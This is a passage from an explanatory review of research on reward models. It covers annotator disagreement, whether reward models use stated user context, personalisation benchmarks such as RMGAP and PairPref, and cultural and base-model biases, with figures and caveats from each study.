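The 68% in the ChatGPT test is within the range of 63% to 77% that early RLHF studies found between different people. The two figures describe different people and pairs, and a sample of 75 comparisons from ten people is small, so their similarity does not establish that hardly any of the disagreement is lasting. But the lower rate for slight preferences suggests that weak preferences contain much of the noise. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) also links disagreement to indecision, finding that annotators who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice were more likely to disagree with others.

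Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, looked for choices that are hard to justify by any purpose. They had GPT-4o compare the answers in two safety datasets by 21 principles, one at a time. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs, and in the rest they agreed or favoured neither answer. When the principles agreed, human labels still contradicted them 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's harmlessness data, and 14% to 20% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF, depending on whether people judged safety, helpfulness or overall quality. Many of these labels may be mistakes, while others may reflect a consideration missing from the list or an error by GPT-4o. Reward models that Buyl and colleagues trained on the two datasets contradicted the agreed principles about 22% and 13% of the time, respectively, so they learned much of this behaviour, whatever its cause.

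### Telling judges about the user's purpose

If judges disagree because they imagine different users, describing the user should bring them closer together. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Contextualized Evaluations*. From 3,580 queries in five collections used to evaluate language models, they kept the 1,881 that three language models all judged to need more context. Models then wrote about nine follow-up questions per query, with answers, about things like the user's goals, expertise or preferred response length. For "Is coffee good for you?", a follow-up might establish that the user has high blood pressure. People who checked a sample found roughly three-quarters of the questions important.

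The researchers compared three pairs of language models under three conditions. In the first, neither the models nor the judges had the context. In the second, only the judges had it, and in the third, both did. For each model pair and condition, three people judged the answers to each of 100 queries, giving 2,700 human ratings in total. Five AI judges per model pair rated answers to the full set of queries.

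Malaviya and colleagues report that context raised agreement by 3 to 10 percentage points, but that range mainly describes the AI judges. For people, most of the gains were between about 3 and 5 points, and only the largest, 8.7 points, was statistically significant. Agreement is the share of judgements that match the majority for that pair, so a two-to-one vote counts as 67%. Three people choosing at random would average between 63% and 75%, depending on how often they declared a tie. The human judges averaged 66% to 71% without context, which is hardly better than chance, and 71% to 76% with it.

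Some of the gain in agreement may have come from the procedure, because people with context had to check each answer against each of the user's requirements before giving an overall preference. This shared checklist could produce agreement even if the requirements mattered little to a real user. Still, when they had the context, both human and AI judges gave fewer reasons based on style and more based on content.

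Context could also reverse which model won. The first two conditions give the clearest comparison, because the models wrote their answers without context in both. The table shows the percentage of queries each model won, in the order named, and the remainder are ties.

| Models | People, no context | People, with context | AI judges, no context | AI judges, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Flash | 40–49 | 41–51 | 39–53 | 54–46 |
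| Claude-3.5-Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B | 59–38 | 46–36 | 47–47 | 45–55 |
| Gemma-2-27B and Jamba-1.5-Large | 39–54 | 37–50 | 55–39 | 47–53 |

The AI judges switched to the other model in two pairs and went from a near tie to a clear preference in the third. People kept the same favourite in all three pairs, but they reversed their preference in two when the models also had the context. GPT-4o went from losing 40–49 to winning 53–33. The models wrote new answers with the context, however, so the change partly reflects how well each model used it.

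These totals do not show how often context reverses a preference between two particular answers, because individual verdicts can change in both directions and leave the win rate unchanged.

### Experts and crowdworkers as judges

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) reanalysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of responses. The two experts disagreed with each other half the time, so any verdict for the experts as a group would often depend on a tie-breaking rule. Jha therefore concentrated on the 2,885 comparisons where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers. The two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these comparisons. Their verdicts differed in 23.6%, counting cases where one group chose a winner and the other called a tie.

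In MT-Bench, a smaller set of 246 comparisons, the corresponding figures were 8.5% and 30.5%. The two groups there were the benchmark's authors and recruited experts, so the result is weak evidence about laypeople. In each dataset, Jha got the same ranking of six language models from either group's verdicts.

Suppose experts and crowdworkers judge the same 1,000 contests between models X and Y, and pick opposite winners in 92. If the experts pick X in 46 of those and the crowdworkers pick X in the other 46, X's total number of wins is the same with either group. A leaderboard uses only the total, but a reward model trains on each comparison. In those 92 cases, it would learn to favour one answer from the expert labels and the other from the crowd labels.

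The effect on the reward model would depend on whether the reversals followed a pattern. If experts consistently preferred more precise answers to medical questions, for example, the model could learn to score those answers higher. Scattered reversals would largely average out in training. Jha expects the choice of annotators to affect reward models but did not train any to test this.

The stable ranking was also partly luck. Changing the group of judges typically shifted a model's win rate by about two percentage points, and two of the six models were less than one point apart. When Jha resampled the comparisons, the ranking changed 28% of the time. With ten models spread evenly over the same range, the estimated chance of a change rises to 86%, and with twenty a change is almost certain.

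It is unclear how much of the 9.2% comes from expertise, because noise alone could produce a figure of this size. If experts and crowdworkers had identical preferences and everyone picked the better answer 82% of the time, two experts who agreed with each other would still oppose two crowdworkers who agreed with each other in about 9% of the comparisons where both pairs agreed internally. An error rate of 18% is realistic, since it implies that any two people agree about 70% of the time, close to the rates in early RLHF studies. Comparing two pairs of crowdworkers in the same way, or asking everyone twice, would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

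Jha also had three AI judges compare the MultiPref answers in both orders. On items where a judge's verdict did not depend on the order, all three agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. Across all items, the differences shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and two of them could have been due to chance. Jha suggests that the judges may have learned from crowdworkers' preferences during training, but could not check this. If the difference is real, a developer who validates a generative reward model against crowd labels will slightly overestimate how well it agrees with experts.

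### Experts as users

An expert judge and an expert user may prefer an answer for different reasons. A pharmacist judging answers for a patient may reject one with a wrong dose. The patient would reject it too if they knew about the error, so expertise here improves the judgement without changing which answer is better. A nurse who asks the painkiller question for work needs a different answer than the patient does, even if both answers are correct. MultiPref can't separate the effect of better judgement from the effect of different needs, because its experts judged answers to other people's questions. Zhang and colleagues found that errors play a part in 14% of its disagreements and complexity in 10%.

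Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, came closer to studying experts as users. Five experts judged long reports that AI systems had written in answer to research questions. In one part of the study, four of the experts judged reports on existing questions in or near their fields. In another, all five judged reports on questions they had written themselves about topics they knew intimately. An AI judge's overall scores matched the experts' preferences in 65% of comparisons for the existing questions and 57% for the experts' own.

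We would expect this if people who ask their own questions have needs that an outside judge can't easily infer. However, the eight-point difference could easily be chance, since the two parts had only 60 and 75 comparisons, and they also used different questions and slightly different AI systems. The pattern reversed for judgments of whether each passage of a report was relevant, where the AI judge agreed more often with experts who had asked their own questions (55% of the time against 43%).

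Experts also often disagreed with each other. When two experts judged the same reports in the main part of the study, they agreed on only 55% of pairs, counting a tie declared by only one of them as a disagreement. Hwang and colleagues found that one expert's rankings followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave much more weight to whether the citations supported the claims. Two equally knowledgeable researchers may therefore want different reports, perhaps because one needs an overview and the other needs sources to cite.

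Malaviya and colleagues varied the user's expertise while keeping the question and answer the same. GPT-4o answered, without context, questions for which expertise should matter, and a second language model rated how relevant each answer would be to users ranging from complete beginners to experts. The second model rated the answers as more relevant to people with a basic understanding than to experts, for whom they lacked technical depth. No beginners or experts took part, and people checked the model's ratings only for age, culture and income, where the correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.28 to 0.65. The second model also rated one answer at a time, so the study did not measure how often a beginner and an expert would choose different answers from the same pair.

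## Tests that change only the context given to the reward model

A reward model may ignore a user's purpose even when the prompt states it. To test for this, researchers use the same request and two answers, A and B, with two contexts, one that makes A better and one that makes B better. The reward model passes if it scores A higher in the first context and B higher in the second.

The difference r(x,c,A) − r(x,c,B), where *c* is the stated context, has to change sign when the context changes. A change in one answer's score isn't enough, because a sentence about the user may raise or lower both scores equally. A model whose ranking never depends on *c* is right in one context and wrong in the other, so it scores 50% however good its rankings are in general. If a model ignored the context on a share *s* of the pairs and used it perfectly on the rest, its accuracy would be 1 − s/2. An accuracy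 of 75% could therefore mean that the context made no difference on half the pairs, although some of the errors may come from misunderstanding the context.

### Preference reversals

In 2024, Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to build a dataset for this test. It has over 20,000 records, and each context is paired with another that reverses the preference between the same two answers. In one version of the dataset, the context is a criterion, a short sentence about what the answer should contain, and in the other it is a scenario that led to the request.

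In the pineapple-on-pizza example, answer A mentions vitamin C, manganese, fibre and the topping's Canadian origin in the 1960s, and answer B covers sales, customer choice and supply chains. Each criterion names the subject the essay should cover. The matching scenarios describe a student finishing a project for a nutrition class and a student entering a business studies competition. In a blind check of 100 samples, people chose the intended answer 97% of the time when given the criteria and 95% when given the scenarios.

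Without any context, every model scored between 49% and 52%. The table shows the accuracy of models not trained on the new data. UltraRM and Mistral RM are scalar reward models, Prometheus-2 is a language model trained as an evaluator, and the others are general language models prompted to score answers.

| Model | Criterion | Scenario | User profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 67.9% | 63.4% | 57.9% |
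| Llama 3 (70B) | 72.6% | 66.9% | 63.2% |
| Prometheus-2 (7B) | 79.9% | 67.5% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 85.0% | 74.5% | 75.9% |
| Mistral RM (7B) | 86.7% | 74.9% | 70.7% |
| UltraRM (13B) | 87.6% | 77.3% | 74.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 92.5% | 81.1% | 79.6% |

The two lowest rows show language models not trained to follow instructions. Both scalar reward models did much better, scoring about 87% with criteria, but they lost 10 to 12 points when they had to infer the user's needs from a scenario. By the formula above, a model that ignored a quarter of the criteria and 45% of the scenarios would get UltraRM's two scores. A criterion is also an easy hint because it often shares words with the right answer. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that they made the preferences rather easy to judge once the context is known, to avoid ambiguous cases.

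The last column comes from a different test, in which GPT-4 Turbo chose between the answers on behalf of five invented users and the models then tried to predict its choices from each user's profile. The 50% floor doesn't apply to each profile, since a user's preferences may match ordinary taste. GPT-4 Turbo matched its own labels only 74% of the time, so some of the errors in this column may come from the labels.

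Accuracy was lower again on 918 comparisons that the researchers assembled from another dataset, using system prompts (standing instructions to an assistant) as the context. The same eight models scored between 56% and 69%. Nobody designed those answers to be clear reversals, which may explain part of the drop, but real requests are seldom clear reversals either.

### Nonsense and negative instructions

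Pitis and colleagues also added two instructions that should override ordinary human preferences. The first described a game of nonsense in which the rating should be random and unrelated to the answer. A model that followed it would agree with the ordinary human preference half the time. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, UltraRM still agreed 72% of the time, compared with 77% when it had no instruction. On a second dataset, Preference Bench, UltraRM's agreement fell from 89% to 60%, but Mistral RM still agreed 81% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement was within one percentage point of 50% on both datasets.

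The second instruction called for bad examples and for the model to rate poor answers higher, so agreement should have dropped well below 50%. UltraRM stayed at 72% on the Chatbot Arena conversations. GPT-4 Turbo fell to 39% and Llama 3 Instruct (70B) to 35%, so both moved in the right direction but still failed to reverse many choices.

These odd requests probably overstate the practical problem for scalar reward models. Such a model's training data has plenty of prompts that resemble a sentence about the user's job, but nothing like a sentence about how to assign ratings. Still, the results show that a plainly worded context can have almost no effect on the ranking when it conflicts with what people usually prefer.

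### Four answers and four prompts

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, extended the design to four answers and tested newer reward models. They took requests from existing benchmarks and had a pool of seven language models write four answers to each in contrasting styles, which varied in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model, given all four answers, then wrote a new prompt for each, describing a need that this answer would meet best. Each prompt was also paraphrased twice, making twelve prompts per set of answers. The benchmark has 1,097 sets and 13,164 prompts.

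One set is about the meaning of "armed robbery". In one prompt, the user is drafting legal documents and needs a terse, formal definition. In another, the user is planning a safety workshop for teenagers and needs a long, casual explanation with examples. A reward model that ignored the prompt would always rank the same answer first, which would be correct for one prompt in four, and it would get exactly half of the pairwise comparisons right.

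Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models, counting a language model once for each way of prompting it to score. The scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B did best on pairs, at 69.97%. The much larger Qwen3-235B did best when choosing among four, at 49.27%. This table gives the percentage of correct choices among four for some of the models.

| Reward model | Type | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
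|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 56 | 45 | 42 | 53 | 49 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Scalar | 43 | 38 | 35 | 41 | 39 |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four | Generative | 53 | 43 | 49 | 52 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, judging each good or not | Generative | 50 | 37 | 42 | 46 | 44 |
| Qwen3-235B, scoring each from 1 to 10 | Generative | 42 | 26 | 30 | 41 | 35 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Implicit | 32 | 31 | 29 | 31 | 31 |

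Arithmetic explains much of the drop from 70% to 49%, though Zhou and Li take it as a sign that models can't reliably pick the best of several answers. To choose correctly among four, a model must get three comparisons right, and if its errors were independent, 70% accuracy on each would give only 34%. Since the actual figure is 49%, the errors evidently cluster, with the model handling some prompts well and others hardly at all.

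The scoring method mattered as much as the model. Qwen3-235B fell from 49% to 35% when it scored each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 10 instead of ranking the answers together. Ties probably account for part of the drop, because whole-number scores often coincide and the benchmark counts a tie as an error. Ties would also explain why the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got only 30% of pairs right with this method, when guessing would get 50%. Among models that share the same base, the scalar Tulu model beat its DPO counterpart by eight points. The DPO model's implicit reward scored only six points above a model whose scores don't depend on the prompt.

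Most models did best on chat and safety questions. Reasoning was hardest for the scalar and implicit models. Zhou and Li suggest this may be because correct solutions to a mathematics problem can't differ much in style. Writing was hardest for most of the generative models. The writing answers are the longest in the benchmark, averaging about 1,450 tokens, and may contain more distracting variation.

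The paraphrases test whether a model gives the same ranking when only the wording of the prompt changes. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B ranked all four answers identically under three wordings in 58% of cases, while Qwen3-235B did so in 16% when ranking them together. The program shuffled the answers before each joint ranking, so sensitivity to their order may partly explain the lower figure. Consistency means little without accuracy, since a model whose rankings didn't depend on the prompt at all would be perfectly consistent. The two DPO models were consistent in 56% and 59% of cases, about as often as the best scalar model, but were far less accurate.

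This design is less tightly controlled than the preference-reversal test, because the tailored prompts often reword the whole request and not only the user's situation. The highest score one could reasonably expect is also uncertain. Two language models vetted every set, a third settled their disagreements, and the researchers inspected a fifth of the sets by hand, but they did not report how often people would choose the intended answer. A score of 49% would be less poor if people chose that answer only 80% of the time.

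### Withheld user profiles

The best score on another recent benchmark, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), was 75.94%, but this is a different kind of result. The benchmark uses 2,830 questions from different users about the arts, lifestyle and society, each with a list of points the user wanted covered. Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that covered those points and one that deliberately avoided them. In the main test, the reward model received the question and the two answers but not the user's profile.

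The model therefore does not see the information that determines the right choice, so a low score cannshow that it ignored that information. The test measures how well general taste predicts personal taste. In one example, a user has a problem at work and wants advice on talking to a supervisor. The preferred answer encourages that conversation, while the other turns to technical matters. Many people who know nothing about the user would make the same choice.

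Gemini-3-Flash scored highest, at 72% to 76% depending on the subject. The best scalar model reached 75% on questions about society, and GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 65% and 74%. Gemini-3-Flash scored 98% to 99% when the prompt included the user's list of points. The choices are therefore clear once the need is explicit, but this is an easy test of using context because the preferred answers had been written from the same lists.

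The two answers seem to differ in general quality, although Ma and colleagues conclude from human ratings that they differ only in how well they suit the user. On the paper's scales from 1 to 5, the preferred answers scored about 0.3 to 0.7 points higher for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, compared with about 3.4 points higher for the user's own criteria. Simple classifiers given only function words or features such as sentence length picked the preferred answer 61% to 65% of the time. Paraphrasing all the answers changed the reward models' accuracy by no more than about two points, so the models probably didn't depend on exact wording, but some of their success without a profile may reflect quality or style.

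The experiment closest to a test of whether reward models ignore context added the user's profile, which consisted of ten past questions with their explanations. This lowered average accuracy. When a separate model first turned the profile into a list of likely requirements, accuracy recovered and was often higher than with no profile, so the history contained useful information. Reward models trained on personalised data gave mixed results. The profile helped in 12 of 15 combinations of method and subject with an 8-billion-parameter base, but in only 5 of 15 with a 3-billion-parameter base. However, a list of old questions is much harder to use than the statement "I am a nurse", because the model has to infer what the user wants now from what they asked before.

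### Reversing a user's past choices

Past comparisons are more direct evidence about a user, and a researcher can reverse them without changing the answers. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested reward models trained to read a user's earlier choices before scoring new answers. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the history, so that it described a user with the opposite taste. The models kept 86% of the predictions that had been correct before the swap.

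Adding the history raised the models' accuracy on one training set from about 50% to between 97% and 100%, so they had not ignored it. But their accuracy on new comparisons from the same source was only 52% to 53%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as recognising which questions a user had asked, and made little use of which answers the user had chosen. The models had only 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and the users were simulated, so results may differ with larger models or real users.

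*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness in ordinary reward models, which did not improve when the prompt included example comparisons. A model designed to learn from such examples followed reversed standards with up to 89% accuracy, even when the examples favoured harmful or dishonest answers. Following context is therefore not always desirable, and a developer would have to decide which standards a user may reverse.

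### Scoring one answer at a time

Some tests score a single answer under different descriptions of the user. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer 127 questions, then had three reward models score the answers with and without a description of the user's psychological state. When the user was described as distressed and vulnerable, one model's scores rose by 0.76 standard deviations, while the other two models' scores fell by about 1.1.

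The scores clearly respond to context, but without a second answer to compare, we can't tell whether any ranking would change. In the two models whose scores fell, a description of a driven, assertive user lowered the scores by almost the same amount. The presence of a description seems to have mattered more there than its content, and a shift of that kind could cancel out when two answers are compared. Harry and colleagues treat every shift as a fault because they hold that the quality of an answer should not depend on who asked. That is hard to accept for the painkiller question, where an answer that is good for a patient is bad for a nurse.

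Single answers are also harder to judge than pairs. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) contains 403 conversations in which something the user said earlier should still apply, carry over to a new task or no longer count. In one, a user who wanted only online options later accepts a mix of online and in-person ones. In each pair of replies, one uses the history properly and the other contains a single deliberate error. Language models acting as judges picked the proper reply 89% of the time when they saw both, but when they scored each reply separately, the proper one scored higher in only 63% of pairs.

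Almost all of the remaining pairs were ties. The faulty reply scored higher in only about 1% of pairs, and breaking the ties at random would raise accuracy to 81%. The judges' scores were often too coarse to reflect the error. This coarseness matters most for generative reward models that grade answers one by one, since scalar models produce finer scores and rarely tie.

In a second part of the study, people and models gave a verdict on each reply instead of a score. Two people recognised 94% of the replies that failed to use relevant information about the user, while the best of the four models with published results recognised 64%. Pointing out the relevant passages helped only slightly. The people recognised 56% of the replies that used information they should have left out. The best model recognised 70%, but it also wrongly flagged about 26% of the proper replies.

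### Tests of newer frontier models

Few of these experiments include the most capable recent models. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested several, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, but as assistants, not reward models. Its selection task is still close to what a generative reward model does. The request, the user's stored preference and four candidate replies stay the same, and only the situation changes. In one of the 1,227 pairs, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market stall. The user has enough credit for hand-poured coffee in one situation, but only enough for coffee from the urn in the other.

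A model succeeds on a pair if it follows the preference in the first situation and gives a relevant reply that sets the preference aside in the second. A model that ignored the situation would succeed on no pairs, and one that chose at random would succeed on 12.5%. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66% of pairs, GPT-6 Astra on 58% and Grok 4.6 on 24%. The other five models succeeded on between 54% and 60%. Claude Opus 5 more often failed to follow a preference that applied (24% of cases) than followed one that didn't apply (12%).

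The newest models use context, but they still fail on a third or more of the pairs. Some of the pairs may be faulty, since GPT-5.5 wrote the situations and another language model checked them. Two people who reviewed 200 pairs agreed almost completely about when the preference applied, but they saw revised versions, not the ones used to test the models. When the models had to write their own replies, both replies suited their situations in at most 18% of the pairs that Lu and colleagues could score.

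### Synthetic contexts and real users

Language models wrote nearly all the answers and most of the contexts in these benchmarks. This gives researchers close control over what changes, but it may make the contrasts cleaner or stranger than those in real requests. In the pineapple example, the prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay, but both answers are a single paragraph. Most prompts are in English and single-turn, so they leave out users who reveal what they need over a long conversation.

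These tests also often use style as a proxy for what the user needs. The five scales that Zhou and Li used can separate a technical answer from a plain one, but a nurse who asks about painkillers needs different facts as well as a different tone. A reward model could learn to match formal answers to formal requests without learning which facts a user needs. Zhou and Li acknowledge that the scales also leave out the user's background and culture.

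An AI judge may give high personalisation scores to text that only seems personalised. *APM* (2026) describes a test in which a language model had no information about the user but was told to write as if it knew them well. The judge's personalisation score rose by 369%.

Checks against human ratings have not been encouraging so far. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained to predict human ratings of personalised answers reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The better AI judges, including GPT-5.4, did about as well. The reward models were small, and the trained annotators agreed with one another only moderately, which limits how well any model could match them. The annotators were also rating answers meant for other people, so even a perfect correlation would not have shown that the answers suited the people who asked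 for them.

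## Tests across cultures and social groups

A reward model can give a wrong score on a cultural question because it lacks knowledge of the culture, even when the prompt names the culture and the name affects the score. If the prompt mentions dinner with a family in Cairo, for example, the model must have learned what is polite there, whereas a request for a short answer only requires it to recognise short answers. Most tests of culture do not distinguish this lack of knowledge from a failure to use the context.

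### Ten cultures and four answers

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 prompts in ten languages, with each language standing for a culture. The prompts cover everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety, and language use such as idioms. Each prompt has four answers and only one counts as right, so guessing would score 25%. A strong language model wrote the right answer after being given accurate reference material about the culture. Models from a wider pool wrote the wrong answers, typically after being given material about another culture, such as American or Mexican customs for a question about China.

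The best generative reward model, Qwen3-235B, chose correctly 76.5% of the time, and the best scalar one, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 73.0%. Seven of the top ten models were generative. The comparison somewhat favored the generative models, because they were instructed to weigh cultural knowledge, values and norms, while the scalar models received only the prompt and the answer.

| Language | Qwen3-235B | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B |
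|---|---|---|
| German | 83.4% | 78.1% |
| Chinese | 81.4% | 74.9% |
| Thai | 79.8% | 73.6% |
| Vietnamese | 78.4% | 69.9% |
| Japanese | 78.1% | 76.6% |
| Russian | 78.0% | 71.5% |
| Korean | 76.4% | 74.0% |
| Spanish | 72.0% | 69.2% |
| English | 71.5% | 75.9% |
| Arabic | 69.9% | 67.6% |

Across the 50 best models, scores were higher and varied less in languages with plenty of training text. Among the top ten, Vietnamese scores varied by 14 points and Japanese scores by less than 5. Qwen3-235B was an exception to the pattern, scoring eight points higher in Thai than in English.

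Comparisons between languages are rough because the questions and the mix of domains differ. Models did best on safety, with most scores near 80%, and worst on values. English, Spanish and Arabic each cover more than one country and have 384 value questions out of 992, compared with 192 out of 800 for the other languages. The larger share of value questions probably lowers their averages, and Qwen3-235B scored lowest in these three languages.

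A perfect score may not be possible. Annotators agreed 72% of the time on whether the supposedly right answers suited the culture, and 81% of the time on whether the other answers were false. They were students who worked from reference material and machine translations. In one English item, the right way to decline a colleague's invitation is to end by saying you look forward to another time, and one of the wrong ways is to end by saying "maybe" there will be a next time. It is hard to see a cultural difference between the two.

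CARB doesn't present the same four answers under a second culture, so it can't measure preference reversals. Since stronger models wrote the right answers, a reward model could pick some of them for their general quality without considering the culture. The benchmark is still informative, because its scores correlate with how well policies trained with the same reward models perform on other cultural tests.

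### Cultural content and surface cues

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether scores depended on an answer's cultural content or its surface features. They edited 100 correct answers in each of three languages (Arabic, Chinese and Spanish) in four ways. In one example, the question is which beliefs about China are true, and the original answer, in Chinese, describes an emphasis on harmony within the group.

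- Changed concept: the answer describes an emphasis on individual independence instead.
- Removed label: "Chinese people" becomes "people".
- Changed language: the same answer appears in Spanish.
- Rephrasing: the wording changes but the meaning doesn't.

Only the first edit makes the answer wrong, so it should affect the score most. It did in three of the ten reward models: the scalar Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and two large generative models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B. These three also had the highest CARB scores of their type in the experiment. In the other seven, surface edits affected the score more than the change in content did.

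Some of the surface edits can make an answer worse, however. Someone who asks in Chinese may be unable to read Spanish, so a lower score for a Spanish answer is reasonable, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing the label makes an answer less clear. For the generative models, they measured the probability each model assigned to the answer's text. A change of language can lower this probability for reasons unrelated to quality. The measure correlated with the models' ordinary verdicts at 0.53 to 0.71. Like other tests that score one answer at a time, this one doesn't show whether an edit would have changed which answer ranked first.

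A related test paired a prompt in one language with the same answer in ten languages. All five scalar models scored the translations unevenly. The Skywork model, built on Qwen, was most consistent with Chinese prompts, while two models built on Llama and Gemma favoured English. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause is the mix of languages in the base models' training text. If so, the bias came from the base models, and training on pooled comparisons did not remove it.

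### Training on cultural judgements

Zhang and colleagues developed a training method called Think-as-Locals to make generative reward models rely more on content. The model first writes criteria for a good answer in the relevant culture, then compares two answers. It receives a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, plus a bonus based on how much the written criteria raise the probability of the correct verdict.

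The method raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 62.6% to 78.8% on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB, and that of a 32-billion-parameter model from 71.4% to 84.3%. The same models gained a little over three points on M-RewardBench, a general multilingual benchmark. The trained models were also more sensitive to changed concepts and less sensitive to surface edits.

Most of the gain on CARB seems to come from the training data. When Zhang and colleagues retrained a rival 7-billion-parameter model in a comparable way, it reached 75.5%, only about three points behind. Nearly half of the training examples (15,459 of about 34,700) came from the process that produced CARB. The models may therefore have partly learned to recognise answers written from the wrong reference material, a skill that would be less useful with real users.

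In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained much smaller scalar reward models for prompts that name the culture but not the relevant norm. They collected about 1,600 norms from existing datasets and had language models turn them into 4,192 everyday situations in 19 cultures. An AI evaluator that knew the norm scored candidate answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained Bradley-Terry models on the resulting pairs. They compared these models with general reward models on two tests, using best-of-N selection with 16 candidates. NormCompass is their own test, scored from 1 to 5, and CultureForest is a separate one.

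| Method of choosing | Parameters | NormCompass | CultureForest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 3.60 | 56.9 |
| CRISP | 0.6 billion | 3.87 | 58.9 |
| CRISP | 4 billion | 3.92 | 60.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | 4 billion | 3.71 | 55.4 |
| QRM-Gemma-2 | 27 billion | 3.80 | 56.2 |
| INF-ORM-Llama-3.1 | 70 billion | 3.83 | 55.4 |

CRISP's gains over random choice are modest. In the CultureForest results, all seven general reward models that Yuan and colleagues tested chose worse answers than a random draw would have, and all did slightly worse with 16 candidates than with eight.

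An example from a farewell party in a German workplace suggests why. Custom there favours opening a gift in front of the group, but the general reward models preferred the advice to thank everyone warmly and open it later in private. Such a courteous default might generally be preferred in pooled comparisons, although the experiment did not trace where the models' preference came from.

The same AI evaluator produced the CRISP labels and scored NormCompass, but its scores correlated with people's about as well as people's scores correlated with each other (0.75 and 0.71). *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) instead used two datasets of human preferences and opinions, PRISM and GlobalOpinionQA. Its method balances the preferences of different communities and improved reward models for minority groups by up to 7 points across seven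 countries.

### Opinions of social groups

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compares reward scores with people's answers to opinion questions. Each question is used as a prompt, and each response option is scored as a reply. To convert the scores into shares that add up to one, Elle raised *e* to the power of each score and divided each result by their sum. Alignment with a group is 1 if these shares match the shares of its members who chose each option, and 0 if the two sets of shares are as far apart as possible.

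Suppose 70% of a group answers yes to a question and 30% answers no. A reward model that scores "yes" 0.85 higher than "no" produces the same shares, so its alignment is 1. If all its scores were five times as large, the shares would be about 99% and 1%, and the alignment would drop to 0.71. A model that scored both answers equally would have a higher alignment, 0.80.

Elle tested seven open reward models from 2023 on 493 questions from American opinion polls and on PRISM, with 60 social groups in each dataset. On PRISM, alignment with the participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models, and alignment varied more between models than between groups. But the models largely matched the same groups best. On the American polls, the rank correlation between models averaged 0.67. The models came closest to people from the South and people with less formal education, and matched some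 religious groups and people with more extreme political views less well.

Part of this shared ranking could reflect how united each group is, rather than the models favouring the same people. A model that gives nearly equal scores would be close to any group whose members are divided and far from any group that mostly agrees.

Elle then named the target group in the prompt, using a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question with the relevant answer filled in. None of these reliably brought the scores closer to the group's opinions, and most models' scores were closer without them. The differences were statistically significant but small, with effect sizes of 0.06 to 0.15. On a test of stereotypes, the added descriptions made two models more likely to favour stereotyped sentences and one less likely.

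The prompt specified the group, but the reward models made little use of it, so they appear to have ignored context they were given. The survey format may be partly responsible, because reward models normally score replies in a conversation. UltraRM, one of the seven models, used context much better in Pitis and colleagues' preference-reversal tests.

### Differences that come from the base model

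Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models trained in the same way on the same comparisons can have consistently different values, depending on the language model they started from. Averaging is therefore not the only source of bias. The same developer had trained two reward models on the same comparisons, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, the Gemma model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama model to versions of "Freedom".

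The researchers used ten leading reward models to score every word in the models' vocabularies as an answer to 54 questions of this kind. They then compared the rankings of words from psychologists' lists for agency, such as "success", and communion, such as "family". For questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. The base models' word probabilities differed in the same way before any preference training.

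Christian and colleagues tested whether more comparisons would remove the difference by training their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the difference shrank at first but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. Removing it seemed to require about 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma ones after 100,000.

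These results weaken the claim that averaging is to blame, because some of what looks like labellers' taste came from the base model. The two causes may also reinforce each other, since the base model's leaning could decide the ranking when labellers split evenly. Christian and colleagues did not test this, and they studied value words rather than the preferences of particular cultures.

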